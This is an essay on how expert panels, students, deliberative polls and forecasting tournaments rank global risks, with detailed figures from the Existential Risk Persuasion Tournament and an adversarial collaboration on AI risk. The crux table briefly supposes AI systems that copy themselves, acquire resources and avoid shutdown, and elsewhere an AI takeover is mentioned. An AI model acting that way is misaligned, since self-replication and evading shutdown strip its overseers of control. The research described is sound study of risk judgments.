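The Copenhagen Consensus instead started with solutions, asking which would do the most good for the money. In 2004 the Danish political scientist Bjorn Lomborg invited eight leading economists to spend five days ranking responses to the world's problems. Before the meeting, economists had cut a very long list of problems to ten, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Giving Aid Effectively*. The Christian Science Monitor's *How do you rank world misery?* describes how a specialist wrote a paper on each problem, arguing that tackling it would be the best investment, and two other scholars wrote opposing papers.

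The economists judged proposals mainly by their benefit-cost ratio. A project that costs $1 billion and produces benefits worth $40 billion has a ratio of 40. They met in private. According to their press release, Copenhagen Consensus (2004), they had 38 proposals to consider, of which they ranked 17.

Eighty students from 25 countries did a parallel exercise. *Epilogue* (2009) reports that the students heard the papers' authors and opponents each day, argued for and against each problem in groups, and voted. The table combines the economists' list, from the Minneapolis Fed's *Copenhagen Consensus Priority Proposals*, with the students' list, from the Copenhagen Consensus Center's *Youth Forum 2004 Final ranking* (2004). The students ranked trade barriers and migration eighth and tenth, but it is unclear which ranked higher.

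| Place | Economists' proposals | Students' problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Control of HIV/AIDS | Malnutrition and hunger |
| 2 | Vitamins and minerals for the malnourished | Communicable disease |
| 3 | Free trade | Governance and corruption |
| 4 | Control of malaria | Education |
| 5 | New agricultural technologies | Conflicts |
| 6 | Small-scale water technology | Sanitation and water |
| 7 | Community-managed water and sanitation | Financial instability |
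| 8 | Research on water use in farming | Trade barriers or migration |
| 9 | Cheaper business start-ups | Climate change |
| 10 | Easier migration for skilled workers | Migration or trade barriers |
| 11 | Infant and child nutrition | |
| 12 | Fewer babies with low birth weight | |
| 13 | Basic health services | |
| 14 | Guest-worker programmes | |
| 15 | "Optimal" carbon tax | |
| 16 | Kyoto Protocol | |
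| 17 | A second form of carbon tax | |

The economists' and students' lists look fairly similar, with disease and hunger at the top and climate change near the bottom. Ranking each problem by the economists' highest-ranked proposal for it gives the two lists a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of between 0.4 and 0.5 across the seven problems they share. But the economists ranked free trade third, while the students ranked trade barriers eighth or tenth. The students also ranked education and conflicts high, and the economists ranked no proposal on either.

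People who agree about a problem can also disagree about what to do. Both panels thought disease was among the most urgent problems, but the students' preferred response was to expand basic health services, which the economists ranked thirteenth. A survey about problems alone would have missed this difference. Similarly, a class could agree that AI is the greatest danger but disagree about whether to pay for technical research or campaign for a ban.

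The Economist, which co-sponsored the event, emphasized that the students had ranked climate change ninth out of ten. Critics had suspected that older economists cared little about warming because they would not live to see it, and the students' ranking weakens that suspicion. But it is poor evidence that climate change belonged so low, because the students had listened to the same authors and critics as the economists. The Copenhagen Consensus Center's *Youth Forum* page describes a similar arrangement at Georgetown University, where almost 40 students and a group of UN ambassadors received the same presentations and ranked the solutions separately. Speakers who misled one panel would probably have misled the other, so a third panel with different speakers would have been a better check.

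### How much had the organisers already decided?

The Copenhagen shortlist included civil conflict and communicable disease but not nuclear war or AI, so neither panel could have ranked either of the omitted risks first.

Lomborg-errors (2009), a website critical of Lomborg, objects that the premises gave short-term problems the greatest weight, so short-term solutions came out as the best investments. Economists normally discount future benefits, counting them for less the later they arrive. At a rate of 5% a year, $100 of benefits a century from now is worth 76 cents today, and at 1% it is worth about $37. A high rate barely reduces the estimated value of a programme that prevents AIDS deaths within a few years, but it greatly reduces that of a carbon tax that mostly helps people in 2100. Changing the rate could therefore move climate change a long way up or down a student's list, even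 if the student had learned every fact about it correctly.

Defenders of discounting reply that money invested now will grow, and that future people will probably be richer and need help less. These are serious reasons for discounting money, but they do not clearly justify giving a death in 2100 less weight than a death today. The same argument affects every risk whose losses fall mostly in the far future, especially human extinction.

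The budget mattered too. Sachs complained in *Seeking a global solution* that rich countries had been urged to raise their aid by about $140 billion a year, 14 times what the Copenhagen economists had to allocate. When there is only about $10 billion a year to spend, cheap health programmes compete with everything else. A larger budget could have paid for them and left money for expensive projects.

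Bach (2009), a Danish economist who had moderated the students' forum, argued that the proposals were too different to compare, that the calculations left out side effects, and that the problems were linked. The Economist also doubted whether the proposals were properly comparable. Holz makes much the same point about links as Bach does when he calls climate change a threat multiplier. If warming causes wars and spreads disease, a calculation that treats it as one of ten separate items will understate the value of preventing it.

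Such rankings still have some use despite these criticisms. To calculate a benefit-cost ratio, people must state assumptions that they could otherwise leave vague, and a critic can then change the discount rate and see how the list changes. But the criticisms do make it hard to attribute the result to the five days of debate. The published lists give the panels' final rankings, but no ranking from before the debate to compare them with.

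When the panels met again in 2008, each student had to say how they would spend an extra $75 billion over four years, according to the Copenhagen Consensus Center's *Youth Forum*. The students put vitamin A and zinc supplements for children first, followed by malaria prevention and rural water supply, according to *The Youth Forum ranked list* (2008). The economists also put supplements first and moved HIV prevention down from the top. Project Syndicate's *Doing Good Efficiently* (2008) attributes that move to progress since 2004. A priority can fall because people have acted on it, even if they still think the disease is just as terrible.

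### Polling people after they have thought about it

The students in Copenhagen were invited and the workshop participants answered adverts, so their results don't show what the public would have concluded. Citizen panels often have the same weakness. In an informal survey, people in Vermont said they feared contaminated drinking water most, and indoor air pollution and radon least. A committee of Vermont citizens then spent a year studying the state's environmental risks and ranked indoor air pollution and radon among the worst, with drinking water in the middle. The year of study may have changed the committee members' minds, but they were not the people surveyed and might have disagreed with them from the start.

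The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to deal with this. Organisers survey a random sample of the population, then invite the same people to discuss the subject over a weekend or in several online sessions. Advisers who disagree with one another check the briefing materials for balance. Participants talk in small moderated groups and agree on questions to put to experts from opposing sides. Then they answer the survey again in private. They do not have to reach a consensus, so they face less pressure to conform than members of a group that must produce one ranking.

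A random sample protects against self-selection only if most of the people invited turn up, and those who accept tend to be more interested in politics. Organisers can compare the first answers of people who attended with those of people who did not attend. Some polls also survey a control group twice without any discussion.

The survey needs factual questions as well as opinion questions to separate learning from other causes of a shift. Suppose half the participants in a poll on catastrophic risks improve on a quiz about what governments spend on each danger and what could go wrong. If AI rises on the lists of 60% of the improvers and 15% of the rest, learning is a plausible cause. If it rises for 40% of both groups, something else probably caused the shift, unless the quiz covered the wrong facts. Even the first result would not be conclusive, because attentive people may learn more and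 also be more easily impressed by experts. Giving a random half of the sample the briefing booklet a week early would be a stronger test, because the organisers would determine who knew more, rather than the participants' own interest.

Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on generative AI in 2023 with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The questions were mainly about how chatbots should advise people and interact with them. Participants could form firm views on these questions without considering whether AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. No deliberative poll from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked people to rank AI against nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Organisers could do this by asking participants to divide a fixed budget among the four risks before and after deliberating, while a control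 group does the same at home.

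## Did four months of argument change forecasters' minds?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked the same people about AI, nuclear war and pandemics, had them argue for months, and recorded their forecasts along the way. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run it, says in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that it began with a grant application he and the psychologist Philip Tetlock made in the summer of 2021. Writers on these dangers often quoted one philosopher's estimates, from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Karger and Tetlock could find no systematic survey that asked a large group of experts about all the dangers.

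The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Hadshar reverses these two totals, but also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so there can't have been only 80. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, 12 in nuclear weapons, 12 in biological risks, 9 in climate and 15 in long-run risks generally. In the previous year, 44% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risks.

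The organisers did not ask for the probability of a climate catastrophe. Climate experts had told them that warming would act too slowly to kill a tenth of humanity within five years, and that its chance of causing extinction would, in their view, be extremely low. The tournament therefore can't show where participants would rank climate change.

### From private forecasts to mixed teams

Participants first made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts. Finally, every team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise one last time. Participants explained their reasoning at each stage, writing more than five million words.

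*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* reports that there were 59 questions. Every forecaster had to predict the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024. Karger said the definitions took about six months to write because earlier discussions of "AI risk" had covered everything from annoyance to extinction.

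Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. The organisers also promised to pay prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030 after those years had passed.

The remaining questions are about 2100, and most of the forecasters will be dead by then. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting contests are poorly suited to existential risks because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. They proposed reciprocal scoring. For each question about a year after 2030, participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The organisers could score these predictions as soon as the tournament ended.

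Suppose the superforecasters' median for some danger is 0.38% and the experts' is 3%. One participant predicted 0.5% and 4%, and another predicted 2% for both groups. Both missed the experts' median by one percentage point, but the first came much closer to the superforecasters' and so earns the better score. The hope is that participants who expect others to weigh the evidence carefully will do the same when predicting their answers.

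Hadshar reports some evidence that people with good reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predict other people's forecasts, are also more accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this holds for forecasts about 2100. People can also score well simply because they know one another. The superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts, but the superforecasters got better reciprocal scores because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members had discussed forecasts for years.

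People who scored high on predicting others' estimates gave lower estimates of every risk themselves. Among the top fifth of scorers, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for the 16 superforecasters and 0.24% for the five AI experts. If people who predict others well also predict the future well, these low estimates deserve extra weight. But people with low estimates could also score well without any special skill, if most participants give low estimates and people assume that others think much as they do.

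### Nearly the same order, very different sizes

The table gives the final median forecasts for 2100. The expert forecasts for AI and nuclear war come from specialists in each danger. The nuclear specialists' figure comes from a reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, and Karger gave roughly the same number.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
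|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6.0 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| Extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.0043% | 0.004% | 0.9 |

The experts and the superforecasters both ranked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, followed by nuclear war, with asteroids and similar risks far behind. Both groups thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, but the experts' probabilities for these two risks were more than seven times as high as the superforecasters'.

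Measured in percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, as the institute reported. Their extinction forecasts differed by 2.6 points for AI and about 0.5 points for nuclear war. In relative terms, they disagreed about nuclear extinction almost as much as about AI.

The experts' ranking also combines estimates from different groups. The 3% comes from 29 AI specialists and the 0.55% from about a dozen nuclear specialists, so perhaps no single expert ranked the dangers this way. If AI specialists exaggerate their own subject more than nuclear specialists do, that alone could put AI first. AI also came first when the experts divided money among the dangers, which is better evidence of their priorities because each person considered the whole list.

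Superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction. This surprised some readers, because Ord had put the existential risk from engineered pandemics at about 33 times that from nuclear war. His definition of existential risk also included permanent collapse, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a reversal.

The order also depends on the deadline. These are the superforecasters' median probabilities of extinction:

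| Cause | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Causes outside human control | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% |

Superforecasters considered AI the least likely of the three causes up to 2030, behind even asteroids, but the most likely up to 2050. For catastrophes, they considered nuclear war more likely than AI at every date, but the ratio fell from 50 times as likely by 2030 to about twice as likely by 2100. Two forecasters with identical beliefs could therefore rank the dangers in opposite orders if one was thinking about the next few years and the other about the century.

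### How far the forecasts moved

On extinction from AI by 2100, both groups lowered their estimates between the private forecasts and the end of the tournament:

| | Private forecasts | Final forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Gap in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Experts' figure as a multiple | 12 | 7.9 |
| Gap in log-odds | 2.54 | 2.09 |

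The gap between the experts and the superforecasters narrowed by about half in percentage points but by less than a fifth in log-odds, and only because the experts lowered their estimate. If each group had treated the other's estimate as just as informative as its own, both would have ended near 1.8%, midway between their starting estimates in log-odds. The superforecasters started below 1.8% and lowered their estimate further.

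The experts' median fell by 0.72 in log-odds, more than the average rose after the Harvard talk (0.26) or after the news articles that Georgiadis tested (0.49). Yet the institute reported that few minds changed during the tournament, even among the most active participants. A median can move this much when few people change their minds, because it depends only on the forecasts in the middle. Suppose that 14 of 29 experts say 3% or less and the other 15 say 6% or more, with several at exactly 3% and several at exactly 6%. The median is 6%. If one of the 15 drops to 1%, the median falls to 3%, even though the other 28 experts haven't changed their forecasts.

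Karger did not want to put much weight on the fall. It is statistically significant if every forecast is treated as independent, but team members read and answered one another, so their forecasts were not. News during those months, perhaps of growing attention to AI safety, may also have reassured the experts. The study had no control group that forecast twice without arguing.

Dropout also complicates the comparison. About 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so only around 39 experts finished. Yet the final median for AI specialists includes forecasts from 29 of the 32. It therefore probably includes the last forecasts of people who left before they met a superforecaster, and those who stayed may have changed their forecasts more than the medians suggest.

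Movement on the other risks was small or hard to measure. The groups also came somewhat closer on extinction from AI by 2050 and on extinction from any cause by 2100, though large gaps remained. On the shorter-run questions, too few people had given early answers for the organisers to compare them with the final ones, which Karger called a design flaw. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded that, overall, neither side had materially changed the other's views.

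The superforecasters did change their top priority. As a group, they gave AI the largest share of the hypothetical $50 billion before the tournament and nuclear war the largest share afterward. The experts put AI first both times. Months of discussion may have persuaded some superforecasters that nuclear war deserved more, which would fit the fall in their estimates for AI. Dropout could also explain the switch, because not everyone answered the later survey and a small change in the shares may have been enough to change which risk came first.

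### A general outlook on danger

Participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological risks and nuclear war. This is odd if people base each estimate only on evidence about that danger, since knowing how AI systems learn doesn't help much in understanding how nuclear missiles are commanded.

Karger suspects that people have underlying beliefs about how fragile the world is. Someone who expects governments to respond badly to a crisis has a reason to worry about every catastrophic risk. A forecaster whose estimate of AI risk, high or low, rests on a view of institutions might accept every technical point in a discussion of AI and still keep that estimate, because nobody has challenged the underlying view. The correlation may also help explain why the groups agreed on the order of AI and nuclear war, since a gloomy outlook raises both estimates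 and need not change which is higher.

Another possible cause is that people use small numbers differently. One person may take 1% to mean "very unlikely" and another "alarmingly likely", so their answers would differ on every question even if they expected the same future. In surveys, members of the public give very different estimates when asked for odds instead of percentages, which suggests that this problem can be severe.

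Experts and superforecasters gave almost identical median forecasts for asteroids, which counts against the simplest version of this theory, that experts merely wrote larger numbers. Karger takes this as a sign that experts were not just more alarmed about everything. However, scientists can estimate the frequency of large impacts from the geological record, and participants who knew of that estimate could simply adopt it. Habits with small numbers would matter more on questions about AI, where forecasters have no such record to rely on.

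### Why months of discussion moved so few people

Karger and colleagues write that the result would be puzzling if the participants had weighed evidence about the distant future as Bayesians. They think it makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when they don't risk being embarrassed by the outcome. As evidence, they point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were.

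That evidence fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the start of an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line. Someone who sincerely expects AI to improve exponentially would make unremarkable forecasts for 2024 and frightening ones for 2100, even if they had no fear of embarrassment.

The two groups disagreed surprisingly little about how AI would develop. The median date for advanced AI, defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046 among the AI experts and 2060 among the superforecasters. The experts expected an AI system to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters expected this by 2050. They disagreed much more about AI's effects on the world. The experts gave a 25% chance that the global economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave a 2 to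 3% chance.

A survey after the tournament gives a rough idea of how much the timing of AGI matters. Respondents estimated the chance of extinction by 2100, assuming that AGI had arrived by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%, which narrowed the gap in log-odds by only about a sixth. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to be about what happens once AGI exists, including whether engineers can align it and whether governments will regulate it.

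Some participants blamed a simpler problem, fatigue. Superforecasters and experts had already been working for months by the time they met. In a comment on the institute's announcement, one participant recalled spending 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics. Teammates often took more than a week to reply, and by then the participant had forgotten the details. Others wrote hasty notes that were tiring to read. Another participant had never changed their mind about such a complex topic in a comment thread and kept wanting to set up calls. Several complained about the number of questions.

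Karger accepts much of this. The organisers never required people to meet by video, and they assigned nobody to notice when two people were stuck and help them find out why. But few of the most active participants changed their minds either. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the people who wrote the most may have been those with the strongest opinions. A later project tested the explanation more fairly by giving 22 people more time and closer guidance.

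A different criticism is that many participants barely knew the case for AI risk. Someone could qualify as an AI expert on publications and work history without having read anything about alignment, and Field's later survey of AI researchers makes this plausible. But if ignorance had kept the AI experts' estimates low, months of discussion should have raised them, and instead they fell. The criticism applies better to the superforecasters, who had less experience of the subject and changed their estimates very little. One sceptical participant thought, conversely, that most of the worried people had only a superficial understanding of machine learning and had never dealt with the best objections.

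Karger watched some exchanges in which an expert cited Ord's book, a superforecaster answered that this was only one philosopher's opinion, and they went back and forth without progress. In others, someone pointed out a fact that a teammate had forgotten, and the teammate changed their forecast. An appeal to authority can work only on people who accept the authority, and each group had reasons to distrust the other's. Superforecasters had no track record on events a century away, and experts on a danger may have chosen their careers because they already feared it.

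Experts could not present their full case on pathogens because the rules barred them from sharing dangerous information. One biology expert, who was more worried than the superforecasters, said afterwards that this had made it harder to persuade them. Any debate about engineered pandemics has this problem, because listeners who are told only that the frightening details are secret have little reason to change their minds, even if the details are real.

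The payments may have contributed too. Participants could earn money by persuading others and by predicting what others thought, but on questions about 2100 they earned nothing directly for improving their own forecasts. A superforecaster who learned how worried the experts were could use that to predict their answers and still leave her own estimate at 0.1%. The prizes for explanations depended on votes by teammates, who could vote for a clear or friendly writer even if she hadn't changed their minds.

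Who chose to take part may have affected how much the groups agreed. Three superforecasters told Karger that they didn't want to join because they thought the experts were simply wrong. Some of the most worried experts may have stayed away because they preferred to spend their time reducing the danger. Both absences probably made the groups look more alike. But people who volunteer to argue about extinction for four months may hold firmer opinions than those who don't, which could have made agreement harder.

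Finally, the teams may have hardened people's positions. Participants spent a whole stage with their own group before they met the other side, and one of them wondered whether this had encouraged tribal stubbornness. *Deep Analysis*, an AI-generated comparison of two versions of the organisers' paper, quotes them as saying that dropping anonymity after the private forecasts "may have been a mistake". They suggest keeping forecasts anonymous at every stage, because people find it easier to change their minds in private, where they don't risk looking weak or confused. But that could make participants feel even less connected to their teams. The participant who waited a week for replies felt no connection to a team of about a dozen usernames, most of them anonymous, and wanted groups of three to five instead.

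## Why did eight weeks of adversarial collaboration move so few people?

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament complained about slow replies, hasty notes and a lack of calls. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute addressed most of these complaints in a smaller project, an adversarial collaboration between 22 people.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman pioneered adversarial collaboration. According to *Bioethics and the value of disagreement*, he was frustrated by debates in which scholars talked past each other and cited only the evidence that suited them. In his approach, opponents identify exactly where they disagree and agree on what evidence would settle it. They then jointly gather that evidence and publish the result, whoever it favours. Philip Tetlock, who helped to design the tournament, also uses the method in psychology. *AI assists adversarial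 collaboration in debate on minority salience*, which he wrote with Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes it as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests.

Even scientists who can run such a test rarely give up their theories. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, researchers asked 29 scholars from 13 collaborations whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated, often because they had learned when each side's theory holds.

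No experiment can test whether AI will destroy humanity by 2100, so the institute's participants looked for cruxes, which in this project were questions about the next few years whose answers would change their view of the risk by 2100.

### Eleven against eleven

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, explained their forecasts well and been pleasant to work with. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project, recommended many of them. Several had strong public records on short-range forecasts, so forecasting skill did not neatly separate the groups.

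Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

Over eight weeks, the participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. On each call, the two people summarised each other's views and then tried to think of cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in when forum discussions became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, partly because the sceptics had extra teaching. The organisers asked them to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy on why AI could make this the most important century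 in history, and most attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. The concerned group had no equivalent course in scepticism.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but by only 8% in log-odds. Among the sceptics, five people raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typo, so the group's median rose slightly while its mean fell. In the concerned group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised one.

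The reasons people gave suggest that the sceptics' arguments explain only part of the fall in the group's mean. Three of the six who lowered their estimates cited policy responses to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were taking the danger more seriously than these three had expected. One of them went from 60% to 30%, another from 25% to 20% and the third from 21% to 18%. Their changes account for about three-quarters of the fall, although the first said that policy was only part of the reason. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of it, and one gave no reason.

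People can be wrong about why they changed their minds, and Rosenberg and colleagues had no control group of worried researchers who forecast twice without talking to a sceptic. But if the participants' explanations are right, news during the eight weeks changed their minds more than their opponents did.

The choice of participants made persuasion unlikely. The organisers wanted people who disagreed strongly, and the sceptics had already spent months in a tournament without becoming worried. Anyone the tournament had persuaded to put the risk well above 1% was ineligible for the sceptical group. The project is therefore weak evidence about how eight weeks of discussion would affect someone hearing the arguments for the first time. It is better evidence that more time alone is not enough to persuade people who remain unconvinced after a first attempt.

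### Could each side state the other's case?

Critics of the tournament had attributed the disagreement to the superforecasters' unfamiliarity with the case for AI risk, or to the experts' habit of talking mainly to people who agreed with them. If either explanation were right, people who came to understand each other should have moved closer in their views.

In a final survey, participants named the three best arguments on each side. Rosenberg and colleagues compared each group's account of its own case with its opponents' account of it, and judged that the two matched well. For example, both groups said that sceptics think killing everyone is very hard and the arguments for AI risk are mostly theoretical. Both also said that the concerned group thinks alignment is an unsolved technical problem and competition makes developers careless. The researchers concluded, from what they called moderate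 evidence, that a lack of engagement or understanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement.

The lists differ in some important places, though. A reader commenting under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's case left out its first argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The researchers' list of what the concerned group thought the sceptics believed also leaves out two of the sceptics' arguments: that there is little evidence that AI systems will want to harm large numbers of people, and that 2100 is too soon for AI to be that dangerous. A few individuals did come close to the first. Yet the researchers name AI's goals and the speed of its development as two main sources of the disagreement.

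The omissions may mean little, since each person could name only three arguments. But repeating an argument doesn't show much understanding either, since a participant can write "alignment is hard" without knowing what researchers have tried. Some participants did say that the other group misunderstood them or had its facts wrong. In a stricter test, sceptics would try to tell other sceptics' real arguments from imitations written by the concerned group.

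### What would change their minds?

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and four that they spent about an hour on. For each question, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and their probability of an existential catastrophe if it did. All but one question were about events that might happen by 2030.

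The table gives the median answers to some of them. For comparison, the median estimate of the risk at the start was 0.10% among sceptics and 25% in the concerned group. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
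| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.10% | 20% | 6% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.10% | 5% | 2% |
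| Major powers are officially at war for a year | 2% | 0.20% | 11.5% | 40% |
| US economic growth averages 4% a year or more | 10% | 0.10% | 25% | 25% |

A good crux must be reasonably likely to surprise someone and must matter if it does. An agreed solution to alignment would nearly eliminate the concerned group's fear, but they think it has only a 5% chance of arriving by 2030. Faster economic growth is more likely, but most people in both groups thought it had little to do with the danger.

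Rosenberg and colleagues combine likelihood and importance in a measure called value of information. It starts from a person's uncertainty about the catastrophe, which they measure as entropy:

H(p) = −p log₁₀ p − (1 − p) log₁₀ (1 − p)

Entropy is zero when someone is certain either way and highest at 50%. The value of information is the amount by which a person expects the answer to a crux, C, to reduce the entropy:

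value of information = H(risk now) − [P(C) × H(risk if C) + P(not C) × H(risk if not C)]

In their example, a concerned participant puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of the crux happening at 20%. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%. The organisers never asked what her estimate would be if it didn't happen, because that can be calculated from the other numbers. Her two possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 25%, so the second is (25 − 0.2 × 6.2) / 0.8, or 29.7%.

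Her entropy is 0.2442 now. It would fall to 0.1009 if the crux happened and rise to 0.2642 if it didn't, because her forecast would move from 25% to 29.7%, which is closer to 50%. The expected entropy is 0.2 × 0.1009 + 0.8 × 0.2642, or 0.2315, so the value of information is 0.0127. She can therefore expect learning whether the crux happens to remove about 5% of her uncertainty, whereas learning whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all of it.

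The question could cut her estimate by three-quarters, but there is an 80% chance that she will only become slightly more worried and slightly less certain.

The median value of a person's best available question was 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics. Rosenberg and colleagues knew of no other debate measured this way, so it is unclear whether these figures are unusually low. They also did not ask how people would respond if several surprising things happened together. Several answers could be worth much more than one, but probably less than the sum of their separate values, because the events are related. For example, an AI system that can copy itself is also more likely to be able to write and release other AI systems.

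All these numbers depend on people knowing how they would react to future events, and there are signs that they don't. People in the concerned group estimated what the risk would be if AI systems killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. Their median estimate was 37% when they had about ten minutes to answer. When they had an hour, it was 17%, lower than the 25% they started with. They also often predicted that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but several later lowered their estimates because politicians had begun to pay attention to AI. The cruxes that people named may therefore not be what would change their minds.

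### Why the best shared crux closes so little of the gap

The answer to a question can inform two people without bringing their views closer. To find questions that would reduce disagreement, Rosenberg and colleagues used a second measure, value of discrimination. It measures how much two people's disagreement is expected to shrink when they learn the answer to a crux.

They measure disagreement by asking how much better one person's forecast would score, on a logarithmic scale, if she switched to the other's view and the other was right. They then do the same in reverse and add the two gains. For two people with probabilities p and q, the sum simplifies to the gap in probability times the gap in log-odds:

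disagreement = (p − q) × [log-odds(p) − log-odds(q)]

value of discrimination = disagreement now − [P(C) × disagreement if C + P(not C) × disagreement if not C]

The choice of logarithm changes the size of the scores but not the percentage by which they fall. The calculation below uses natural logarithms.

The METR question was the best crux for bringing the groups together. The pair with the median result on it was a sceptic, whom the researchers call Blake, and a concerned participant, whom they call Yael.

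| | Blake's estimate | Yael's estimate | Gap in points | Disagreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 1.135 |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 1.603 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.923 |

Blake thinks there is a 15% chance that evaluators will find these abilities, and Yael thinks it is 31.5%. The measure uses 22.2%, the probability given by the geometric mean of their odds. The expected disagreement is then 0.222 × 1.603 + 0.778 × 0.923, or about 1.07. That is about 5% less than the current disagreement, or roughly one percentage point of the gap.

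Blake's estimate hardly changes whatever happens, so the pair can converge only if Yael lowers hers. She would lower it by 3.5 points if evaluators found nothing, but raise it by 7.6 points if they found the abilities, which would widen the gap.

Blake and Yael would also expect different results. The expected gap between their estimates falls by 1.8 points using Blake's 15%, but barely falls using Yael's 31.5%. This fits the theorem by Kartik and colleagues that each side expects new evidence to move the other. Blake expects Yael's estimate to fall by nearly two points, while Yael expects Blake's to rise by less than a hundredth of a point.

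The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake, raising the estimate tenfold to 1%, but gives the discovery only a 1% chance. A consistent forecaster can't give a tenfold rise more than a one in ten chance. Someone with a very low estimate could therefore still change it a lot, but the average change they expect must be small.

Rosenberg and colleagues imagine a nearly perfect crux. Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. They agree that the risk would be 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and below 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, with Alice giving it a 1% chance and Bob 44%, so they will agree almost completely once 2030 arrives.

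The one question that looked beyond 2030 was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The concerned group's median forecast was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and every sceptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. The participants also disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 thought it would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely and four saw no effect. Some took it as a sign that AI was very powerful, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it. Both groups included people with each view. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, separates factual premises in arguments about AI risk from causal, definitional and moral ones. The outcome of this forecast would settle the factual question of whether the economy grew, but not the causal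 question of what the growth implies.

### Waiting for one's own side

Each group's most informative question about events by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was about the tournament's superforecasters, and the concerned group's was about five alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Nate Soares.

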